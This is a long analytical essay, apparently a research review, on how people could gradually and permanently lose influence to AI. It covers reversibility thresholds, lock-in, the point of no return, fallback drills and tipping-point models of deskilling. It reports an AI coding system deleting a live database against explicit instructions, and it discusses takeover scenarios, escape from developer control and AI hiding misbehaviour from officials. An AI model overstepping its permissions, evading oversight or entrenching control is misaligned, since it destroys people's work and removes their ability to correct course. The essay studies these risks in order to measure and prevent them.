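*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions that delegate decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can. Before the threshold, an institution can rebuild its human expertise by normal means. Beyond it, rebuilding would take so much money for so long that the institution would rationally keep using the AI, even if there were political will to change.

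The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated, and which of their layers have lost capacity. Sahoo leaves its value for real institutions as a research question. In the paper's simulations, institutions reach it after 8 to 50 years, depending on the assumed rates of decline. That range is wide, but a bigger problem is that the published equation for human capacity has terms for losing it and none for rebuilding it. Capacity therefore can't recover from any level, so the equation can't show that recovery becomes impossible at a particular point.

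Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never returned to its old level after the financial crisis. The paper puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which can't be right, since the total was well over $2 trillion. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they don't show that the government was unable to restore the spending.

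### What could make lock-in last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks this is the best definition available, though it has no bright line because nobody has said how much uncertainty is notable. He also argues that lock-in shouldn't mean a state that nobody can leave, since a dictator's rule could be locked in even if he were able to hand power back, because he might never want to.

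MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of the causes that have so far kept rulers and their values from lasting. His main example, from *AGI and Lock-in*, is a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. The power builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and gives it authority over AI armed forces and police. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

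| What has brought change in the past | How it might stop | What could still end the lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die and their successors want other things | Digital minds don't age, and an AGI can enforce a dead ruler's wishes | The AGI never quite had the intended goals |
| New generations think differently | Rulers choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of children | The designers make mistakes or fall out |
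| Subjects rebel | Police and soldiers are machines that never refuse an order | A faction takes over the machines |
| Rivals conquer or outcompete | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack | The dominant power splits, or someone invents a better weapon |
| New technology upsets the balance | Society has discovered nearly everything it ever will | Discoveries keep coming |

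A government would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, the leaders would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. To last indefinitely, they would have to keep reducing the risk of failure each period.

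These mechanisms mostly involve somebody who wants things to stay the same. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need anyone like that, and it is driven by competition, which MacAskill counts among the forces that normally bring change. Both accounts could be right, because firms and governments could keep replacing one another while people still lacked influence, with each newcomer winning by depending on people even less. Someone assessing lock-in should therefore check whether human influence ever recovers, rather than whether the same organisations are still in charge.

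### How people lose the ability to correct course

Correcting course takes several steps, and failure at one of them can leave a bad arrangement in place. Sienicki and Sienicki list the steps as detecting a danger, understanding it, deciding and intervening, though an automatic limit can sometimes act before anyone understands the problem. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) focuses on the link between noticing and acting. An institution needs a way to record evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry it out. An expert panel falls short of this standard if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. An institution can review an AI system, keep it and still meet the standard, provided it documents its reasons and could still decide differently later.

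*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a four-grade scale that could help judge whether outsiders can still correct course. In the top grade, "strong", an outside body has legal authority to correct, modify or halt an AI system and has demonstrably used it. "Adequate" means that the authority exists and has been used, but its scope or enforcement is limited. "Strained" means that correction is mostly voluntary, internal or indirect, and "failing" means that nobody outside can correct or halt the system. Requiring demonstrated use is sensible, because a power that nobody has exercised for twenty years may no longer work. But the requirement could also mark down a regulator that hasn't needed to step in.

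The threat an institution is supposed to control can push it down this scale. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken them further. Organised crime can take over a city this way. Gangs intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, so fewer people resist, and the gangs gain more power to intimidate and corrupt. The essay partly answers people who ask why nobody would just stop things if they got bad enough.

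The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning, implementation and coordination. AI could weaken all three. People who learn about the world through AI systems may not notice what is going wrong. An office with no caseworkers can't replace its software even if it notices a problem. And countries that no longer trust each other may be unable to slow down together, although each would like to.

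In such a spiral, the critical threshold usually comes while people still have a lot of power. Suppose an AI regulator has 100 investigators and needs 60. As AI spreads, it needs 10 more each year, while AI companies, which get richer as oversight weakens, hire away 5 a year. After three years the regulator has 85 investigators and needs 90. It has kept 85% of its staff and might well look healthy in an annual report, but from then on it falls further behind every year unless something changes.

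Outside help can break a spiral. Federal prosecutors did much to weaken New York's Mafia families in the 1980s, after the city had failed to do so for decades. But humanity as a whole has no outside party to help it. The essay admits that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work like this, and its examples, such as HIV and cults, are analogies rather than evidence about AI. But it does suggest what to monitor. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that every safety review ask whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct errors. A reviewer could ask this years before anyone could argue that a catastrophe had occurred.

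### Grading a loss of control

Permanence can also be a matter of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control over AI systems by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

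They introduced the grades because existing definitions differ on whether a recoverable loss of control counts. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, an ability they might soon regain. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". One incident, in which an AI coding system deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, arguably met the first definition but not the second.

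The grades work less well for slow losses. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to graph. They excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. They also used one estimate of each scenario's economic damage to represent both its severity and its persistence, so no scenario on their graph can be mild but permanent. This measure might show no damage in a world where people lived comfortably and the economy grew, but nobody had any say in how it was run.

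They also use "persistence" to mean how hard a harm is to interrupt, which is different from irreversibility. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. Shredding court records is easy to interrupt, so it has low persistence, but the shredded records are gone for good. A scale for human influence could keep the two axes but measure them separately. Severity could be the share of people whose influence has fallen below a set minimum, and persistence could be the time and money needed to restore it. A legislature would learn much more from a finding that 30% of adults had fallen below the minimum, and that a national government could restore their influence in ten years, than from the word "bounded".

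### Objections to asking about permanence

Almost nothing is strictly irreversible, but people rarely use the word so strictly. A doctor may call a patient's blindness irreversible without denying that a cure might exist in a century. A rule that counts a loss as permanent when the chance of recovery is below a threshold, such as 5%, could also specify how long recovery may take and who would have to achieve it, for example within fifty years and by any coalition of governments likely to form.

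Lock-in can also be good, so it isn't enough on its own to make something a catastrophe. Most people would lock in the abolition of slavery. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that countries might want treaties enforced by AGI to avoid wars, and that leaving everything open risks a fascist takeover later. But he also worries that people who can design their successors will entrench the moral mistakes of their own time. Lock-in is less worrying if it protects ways for people to change course, such as free elections, than if it fixes a particular answer. The distinction isn't sharp, because an electoral system also fixes some answers, such as who may vote, that later generations may have good reason to change.

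A more hopeful objection is that advanced AI might restore the influence people had lost. It could train caseworkers in months instead of years, or explain to legislators what their own laws do. This is a serious reason to doubt long estimates of recovery times, and Sahoo's account mainly considers how AI progress makes recovery harder. But recovery also depends on who decides whether to hand control back. If people can tell an AI system to hand back the benefits office and it reliably does so, they had lost less influence than it seemed. If they can only hope that it will, they need the consent of the system they want to replace. An assessor could therefore count only the ways to recover that don't need the consent of the AI systems, or the companies, that people would be replacing.

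The last objection is that nobody can confirm a loss is permanent until it is too late to matter, and in a case like Greaves's "Secret lock-in" most people might not know even then. A rule that required proof of permanence would therefore fail. A rule can instead rely on evidence about whether people could recover now, some of which they can collect by trying to recover.

### Rehearsing a return to human operation

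*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns firms that depend on AI services, argues that human operation counts as a fallback only if a firm has staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough. If the firm has shut down its manual process or let it decay, the fallback is "fictional", even if the firm's records still list it. A public body could test its own fallback by turning an AI system off for a fixed period and having people run the service.

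*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) sets out something similar for city buildings, power and transport. It has three levels of override, lasting at most 4 hours, 72 hours and 30 days, each with a named fallback. Operators practise them in drills, some of them with members of the public. Many of the fallbacks are simpler automatic rules, such as traffic lights on fixed timings, so a successful drill would show that the city could manage without that AI system, but not that people could do the system's job.

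For a test of human capacity, suppose the benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions a month turns its AI off for 30 days every other year. The results might look like this:

| Year | Decisions a month with AI | Decisions in 30 days without AI | Share of unaided decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 12% |

The second column alone would suggest that the office was improving. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) treats this combination of rising assisted output and weakening unaided performance as a sign that fallback capacity is eroding. It also argues that fallbacks have to work under real pressure, when time is short and the best person to help may be busy. A drill that managers announce months ahead and staff with their best people would therefore be weak evidence that the fallback works.

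The drill should test more than whether staff can process cases. Managers could first plant errors in the AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The office's board should also be free to leave the AI off after the 30 days. If penalties in the supplier's contract prevent this, the office has failed part of the test, however well its staff coped. For the handover, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends stopping the AI's input, giving people a quiet period to recover their concentration, and returning responsibility to them only once they can handle it.

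Drills like this would delay claims and cause some claimants to wrongly lose money. The office could reduce this harm by having staff decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answers, while the AI's decisions still took effect. This would test the staff's skill, but not whether anyone had the authority to turn the AI off.

A pass shows only that one office could manage for a month without its AI while every other AI system kept running. No government is likely to turn them all off at once as a test. A failure doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, since the office might retrain its staff. The natural next step would be to repeat the drill after giving the office, say, two years and $10 million to prepare. If many offices kept failing with generous time and money, that would be the nearest thing yet to a measurement of Sahoo's reversibility threshold. Some institutions, such as an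 army whose rival also relies on AI, might not dare to hold a drill at all. Their refusal would be a reason to doubt any claim that they could go back to working without AI, though it wouldn't prove that they couldn't.

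## Which date counts: the point of no return and its critics

If an office keeps failing its drill even with generous help, an assessor can say that it has lost the ability to work without AI, but not when it lost it. Anyone setting a threshold for a whole society also has to pick a date, and the best-known argument is for using the point of no return rather than the day when the loss is complete.

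### Too late before anything visible happens

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), with career planning in mind. People usually picture a takeover as the day AI systems hold political control of the world. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much, which might be years earlier. He gives three examples:

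- A developer has built a superhuman AGI but not released it. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Conquering the world might still take the AI years, but nobody can stop it.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety research. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
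- Persuasion tools have ruined collective reasoning. AI is not yet very capable at anything else, but politics has become so tribal that there is no hope of getting companies or governments to take the risk seriously.

The persuasion case connects the two slow losses, because a society that has lost its epistemic health may be unable to prevent a later loss of influence. Kokotajlo adds that the people worried about AI might also become worse at seeking the truth and could then miss the date. He quotes Ord, who says that for existential risks in general we should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than on when the event happens.

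Economic statistics may give no warning of the point of no return. As Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but a political faction might still pay for its advice. An unsafe system might not need to persuade many people. If its opponents were a small group of researchers, it would only have to support the respected people who already call them paranoid.

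His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, he says, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to stop them, yet world output did not really accelerate until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth speeds up. Most of the colonies later became independent, so a loss that can no longer be prevented may still be reversed later.

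### The case for a continuum

Kokotajlo published his argument on the forum LessWrong, which later reviewed it. In the discussion of *The date of AI Takeover*, one critic objected that a point of no return depends on what people can do to intervene, so it is not a fact about the world that they could discover. In his example, a 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can hold 19.6 units could catch it during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong could catch it during the first four. Asking when it becomes too late to stop the ball makes no sense without specifying the net.

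The critic expects real influence to be far too complicated to have a single date. A pessimist about AI should think that most of the chance to prevent disaster has already been lost. Some of it was lost when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another participant suggested that if safe AI turns out to be impossible, the date would be 1837, the year of Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer.

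The critic contrasted the point of no return with the day of the takeover, which he considered a physical event with a definite date. That is true if machines suddenly take the planet apart. But if people lose their influence gradually, the moment when the loss is complete is as hard to date as the point of no return, so using it instead would not make a threshold more precise.

The date also depends on which actions count as possible. One defender of the post noted that, in the extreme, there is no point of no return, because somebody always "could" sit down and type in the code for a friendly AI. At the other extreme, if the only possible actions are those people will actually take, the outcome was never open. A usable date needs a standard between the two, such as counting only the actions that a named group has the money, staff and legal power to take, and some realistic chance of agreeing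 on.

Influence can also grow. Another participant pointed out that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that later they will know more and be able to do more. An assessor therefore has to forecast gains in ability as well as losses before saying it is too late.

### Measuring from the influence people have now

Kokotajlo accepted most of the criticism. He said he had always meant the date to be relative to a "we", some group whose influence could shrink. He defines the point of no return as the time when the group loses most of the influence it has now, so by his definition that loss cannot already have happened.

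This makes sense for planning, since nobody can use influence they lost ten years ago. It works badly for deciding whether a catastrophe has happened. Suppose a society's influence falls by 10% a year, and "mostly dries up" means a loss of 80%. Someone who asks in 2030 will put the point of no return in about 2045, while someone who asks in 2040, when 65% of the society's 2030 influence is gone, will put it in about 2055. Because the date is always fifteen years away, we can only decide whether it has passed by measuring the loss from a fixed starting year, as with expected value.

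Another participant defended the date as a simplified model. In the film *Armageddon*, the crew can run out of time to blow up the asteroid before it hits Earth, and the post draws the same distinction for AI. The critic replied that writers should say when they are using a simplified model. Kokotajlo was willing to add a sentence saying so, and his post had already allowed that influence might fade over several years. The critic seems right that there is no single date. But Kokotajlo's practical lesson still holds, because a plan that assumes people can still act on the last day is a bad plan whether or not such a date exists.

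### Spreading importance over time

In September 2022 Kokotajlo published a follow-up, *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR is his abbreviation for "point of no return"). One alternative is "crunch time", a concentrated period of important decisions. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023), written with Kokotajlo's help, starts from all the decisions that affect how advanced AI turns out. Some of these matter more than others, some are easier to influence, and people in government may face different decisions from people in AI companies.

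These decisions might cluster in one period, come in several bursts, or gradually matter less as humanity loses power, in which case there is no crunch time. Even a crunch time is of little use if nobody is confident that it has begun. Someone's estimate of the probability that it is happening now might jump from 5% to 65% after some discovery, or stay at 48% indefinitely. If the loss is slow, the estimate seems more likely to stay in the middle.

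*Timelines to what?* puts numbers on this approach. It starts with a rough estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen, which the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. It then multiplies the share assigned to each period by how much difference one person's work could make if AI develops on that schedule, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed multiplier | Share after adjustment |
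|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The adjustment can reverse a decision. Suppose someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make their work 40% more effective through 2036. On the unadjusted shares, they would give up 15 points of importance and gain 18. On the adjusted shares, they would give up 44 and gain about 17, so they should skip the degree.

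The multipliers are guesses, and the article says they may be totally wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives some reason to doubt them. If advanced AI arrives later, governments and companies will have had years to get used to weaker systems, which might make them quicker to act on good advice. Such a distribution only helps people decide where to put their effort. They can't use it to determine that a catastrophe has happened, because an important decision may well go right.

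### When political will could return

Some writers on AI risk distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. After a hard one, nobody could turn the AI systems off even if every government wanted to. After a soft one, governments could still do it in theory, but they collectively lack the political will. The soft version fits slow losses better, because a bank's lending system will keep running if nobody with the authority tries to turn it off, even if it doesn't resist shutdown.

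Political will comes and goes, which makes a point of no return hard to identify. Mass unemployment could bring a party hostile to AI to power within one election cycle, and an authoritarian leader could reverse a policy much faster. If governments show no interest in restricting AI in 2031 but a great deal in 2035, then 2031 was not a point of no return, even if the situation looked hopeless at the time.

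A soft point of no return therefore requires some reason why the will could not come back. For example, AI companies might fund every party with a chance of winning, or voters might learn about AI only from AI systems that play down its problems. Officials might be unable to find out that a system was misbehaving, so no demand for change could form. A poll showing that few people want restrictions would be weak evidence of any of this. It would be more worrying if polls over ten years showed 70% support for eight different restrictions and parliament passed none of them, although some of the proposals might have been bad.

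### Whose ability

Kokotajlo uses "we" to mean a fairly small group of people trying to reduce AI risk. Losing their influence may be a disaster for their plans, but it doesn't necessarily mean that humans in general have lost influence. For example, if campaigners fail because voters heard their case and rejected it, humans still decided the outcome.

Suppose AI systems from three companies gradually take over a country's tax and welfare offices. The point of no return could then differ by fifteen years, depending on whose ability an assessor considers:

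| Whose ability | What they could do | When they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | Persuade ministers to keep trained staff | 2031, when ministers take advice only from the companies |
| The national government | Rebuild the offices with its own people | 2037, when the last people able to train new staff retire |
| Several governments acting together | Lend staff and force the companies to cooperate | 2046, when all of them have the same problem |

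A coalition that includes the national government can do anything that government can do alone, so the coalition's point of no return can't come before the government's. But the coalition may be the least likely to act. Declaring a catastrophe in 2031 would be premature because the government could still fix the problem by itself, and a warning in 2046 would be useless.

A test for permanence would remove this ambiguity if it specified an actor, a time limit and a minimum chance of recovery. The point of no return would then be the first year in which a panel put that actor's chance of recovery within the time limit below the minimum.

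### Planning, warning and blame

The right date also depends on what people want it for. Someone planning a career can use a rough probability distribution over dates and doesn't need anyone else to agree with it.

A public warning usually needs a single date, because many people have to act on it together, and that date has to leave them enough time. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 10% chance that the point of no return comes before 2034 and a 50% chance that it comes before 2042. If a law takes four years to pass and take effect, a government willing to run a 10% risk of being too late has to start by 2030. A government that plans around 2042 would start in 2038 and run a 50% risk.

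An exact date can mislead. The campaign site DitchAI counts down to 9 October 2027, when it predicts an AI system will be able to escape its developer's control. The site took forecasts of AI hacking ability for August and December 2027 and worked out when the ability would cross a critical level in between. The exact day assumes that both forecasts are for the end of the month. If they were for the start, the same calculation would give 9 September. The site says that events could plausibly move about five times faster or slower. The deadline also isn't a hard point of no return, because people could still regain control afterwards by physically shutting everything down.

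A countdown like this may get attention, but it is especially risky when the loss is slow. Even if the date were right, nothing visible would happen on the day, so people might take the next warning less seriously.

Blame depends on what each person could have done and what they could have known. Suppose a minister in 2030 could have raised the chance of people keeping their influence by 20 percentage points if she had paid to train staff, but she didn't. By 2040, her successor could have raised it by only 2 points before the last opportunity disappeared. The successor was in office at the point of no return, but the first minister missed a chance to make ten times as much difference. The first minister may still deserve some leniency if the evidence in 2030 was much weaker.

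## Models in which gradual delegation crosses a tipping point

People chose all the thresholds discussed so far, such as a 50% loss of expected value or a 5% chance of recovery. Some models of delegation instead produce a tipping point, a level at which a small further change moves a system into a different state that sustains itself. If human skill has a tipping point, researchers could try to find it instead of choosing a number.

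Skill is only part of influence, but people who can no longer do a task without AI would find it much harder to take the task back.

### Two stable states

Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023), in *Key concepts*, explain tipping points with the example of someone leaning back in a chair. A person who leans a little comes back upright, but one who leans too far ends up on the floor and stays there. Both positions are stable, and between them is a balance point where a slight nudge decides the outcome.

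One of the simplest equations that behaves like this is

dx/dt = x − x³ − p.

Suppose x measures how well an office could work without AI, from about 1 (well) to about −1 (badly), and p is the pressure on the office to delegate to AI. The left side of the equation is the speed at which x changes. With no pressure, x settles at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below.

If the pressure slowly rises to 0.3, a capable office's state, x, falls only to 0.79. At a pressure of about 0.385, when x is still 0.58, the good state disappears and x drops to about −1.15. Lowering the pressure to 0.3 doesn't restore the good state, and removing it altogether leaves x at −1. The office recovers only if the pressure drops below −0.385, which would mean that something was pushing staff to practise. This dependence of a system's state on its history is called hysteresis. The Greenland ice sheet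 is a physical example, because it would not regrow at the temperature that melted it.

Lenton and colleagues add that a random shock, as well as steady pressure, can tip a system by knocking it out of a state that is still stable. A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can correct for them. Some blackouts happen this way, when demand for electricity rises faster than the grid's controllers expected.

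### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply these ideas to AI. Their model has three quantities, each between 0 and 1: human capability (H), the share of tasks that people delegate (D) and the capability of AI (K). K stays fixed while the other two change:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the equation for H, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. In the equation for D, people delegate more if the AI is better than they are (γ) and if others around them delegate (δ).

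As long as K is below 1, these equations have two stable states. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all capability. The first state stops being stable only when K reaches 1. But when Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation, capability collapsed at lower values of K, because the variation pushed people over the boundary between the two states. The collapse was steepest at a critical level, K*, of about 0.85. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90 and 0.05 when it was 0.95.

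The threshold, K*, stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the other settings varied. However, the simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI rated 0.85 is only slightly better than they are, which probably helps explain where the threshold falls.

In the model, people stay more capable if the AI sometimes fails, because each failure forces them to practise. With K at 0.9, capability ended at 0.13 if the AI never failed and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Making people do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is accurate but makes the result sound better than it is, since people still lost more than half of their initial capability. Only the strictest rule they tried, which required 40% unaided work, kept capability above 0.5.

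To measure K for real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on professional and academic tests by an expert's score. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023. Under a rule based on K*, the threshold would therefore already have been crossed when hardly anyone had lost any skill to AI. At best, K* marks the point where a slide becomes likely. Park and colleagues call this a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

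Their main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. This close fit is limited support for the model because they fitted only the equation for capability, using each country's internet adoption in place of D. They therefore didn't test whether people delegate more as their skill falls, and without that feedback there would be no tipping point. Much of the variation is presumably the lasting gap between high-scoring and low-scoring countries, which a model can reproduce by starting each country at its own level. Scores may also have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum changes and the pandemic, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't establish the cause.

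### How slow recovery would be

Recovery starts slowly in this model because learning depends on the skill people still have. With the paper's baseline values, someone with no capability who stops using AI initially regains capability at 0.0005 per time unit. Someone with full capability who delegates everything initially loses it at 0.03 per time unit, sixty times as fast.

Learning then speeds up as skill returns, so recovery is much faster overall than at the start. Solving the equation shows that getting from zero to half of full capability takes about 92 time units. That is under eight years if a time unit is a month, and almost a century if it is a year. The paper gives two conflicting figures. One is 78 time units, which matches the equation for a person starting just above zero. The other is about 2,000, which seems to rest on the assumption that learning never speeds up. According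 to the paper's discussion, a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

With the same values, the capability of a person who delegates everything falls from 0.8 to 0.01 in about 146 time units, and it returns to 0.8 in about 105 if the person then gives up AI completely. Recovery in this example is therefore faster than loss. People are trapped because, under the delegation equation, they never delegate less while the AI is better than they are. Unlike Sahoo's equation for institutions, the capability equation allows lost skill to be rebuilt, but only if somebody makes people stop delegating.

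### A boundary between two futures

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a similar feedback loop in one person and prove several results about it. Writing S for the person's unaided skill, D for the share of tasks they delegate and A for the AI's skill, their equations are

dS/dt = S(1 − S)[(1 − D)(1 − S) − ΔDS]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²].

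People learn from the tasks they do themselves and lose skill on the ones they delegate, with Δ setting how fast. They delegate more whenever the AI's average error, (1 − A)², is smaller than their own, and κ sets how quickly delegation changes.

The model has a balance point, called a saddle point, where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a share of (1 − A)/(1 − A + ΔA). A line through this point separates two sets of starting positions, called basins. People who start in one basin end up with full skill and delegate nothing, while those who start in the other end up with no skill and delegate everything.

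If the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5 and Δ is 2, as in the paper's examples, the balance point is a delegated share of one third. The table compares outcomes when the share responds to performance, as in the model, with outcomes when something holds it fixed.

| Share delegated at the start | Final skill if the share stays fixed | Final skill if the share responds to performance |
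|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 35% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0 |

Better AI shifts the tipping point so that more people end up dependent. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a person who is equally skilled can start by delegating at most 11% of their tasks without ending up dependent, and the limit is no higher for a less skilled person.

Early results can be misleading. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 immediately cuts their average error from 0.36 to 0.33. Even their unaided skill rises at first, to about 0.43, because they still do most tasks themselves. But they were past the tipping point from the start, so their skill later falls towards zero and their error settles at the AI's 0.25, while someone who never used AI would approach an error of zero. An annual test of unaided skill could therefore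 show improvement in someone already heading for dependence.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that everyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse than they would have without it, although those in the high-skill basin later catch up. The result assumes that anyone eventually becomes perfect with practice and that the AI never does. If AI became better than any person could be, people who delegated would lose their independence without performing worse, and the loss would never show up in performance figures.

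In one version of the model, people cut back their reliance on the AI twice as fast when it does worse than they do, and more of them keep their skill. But this helps only people who are already better than the AI, since the others get no evidence against relying on it. It therefore doesn't help most beginners, and it would help fewer and fewer experts as AI improved.

Adding a penalty for delegation also helps people who are worse than the AI. With a penalty of 0.21 per delegated task, on the same scale as the errors, people would treat an AI with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were 0.5. The penalty could be extra paperwork or a grading scheme that rewards unaided work.

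### Measured loss of skill

Neither model was built from measurements of people losing skill over many years, and the existing measurements cover much shorter periods. The best known are in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a relative fall of about 21%.

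The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The detection rate with AI switched on, 25.3%, was also lower than before AI arrived. That would be odd if doctors' reliance on AI were the only change, though the difference could be due to chance.

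Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Among the experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a centre where half of the rooms had AI. Doctors may have improved through experience in that time, which could have hidden some loss.

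Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors, whose unassisted work got worse, were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to AI and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result is poor evidence for a lasting loss of skill. Park and colleagues nevertheless used that result to set a forgetting rate of 2% a week. At that rate, doctors who delegated detection completely would lose about two thirds of their ability in a year.

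Park and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. The difference disappeared when students used a version that gave hints instead of answers. The students may have learned less rather than lost a skill they already had. This could matter more for a society than individual forgetting, because a profession can lose a skill if new members never learn it, even if no current member forgets it. None of these studies lasted long enough to test that.

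### Warnings before a tipping point

A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the equation for the office, a small disturbance fades about ten times more slowly at a pressure of 0.38 than at zero. Slower recovery also makes successive readings more alike. If someone measured x once per time unit, the correlation between one reading and the next would rise from 0.14 at zero pressure to 0.83 at 0.38.

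A benefits office could look for this by recording how long its unaided error rate takes to return to normal after each software failure. If recovery took two weeks in 2030 and six weeks in 2034, the office would have reason to worry even if the normal rate had not changed. Estimating correlations takes many readings, so a drill every other year would not be enough.

No one has observed a society cross such a tipping point in delegating to AI, so no one knows how often this warning would fail. Lenton and colleagues describe slowing recovery as a sign that steady pressure is removing a stable state, but a large shock can tip a system before its recovery has slowed much. Recovery can also slow for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage, and cause a false alarm.

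Park and colleagues suggest monitoring for critical slowing down, but it would give only a modest warning in their simulation. In their equations, a small rise in delegation among fully capable people halves in about 3 time units when K is 0.5 and about 9 when K is 0.85. It stops fading only when K reaches 1. In the simulation, random variation causes capability to collapse when K is around 0.85, so the collapse would come while small rises in delegation were still fading fairly quickly, though more slowly than before.

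### If the decline is smooth

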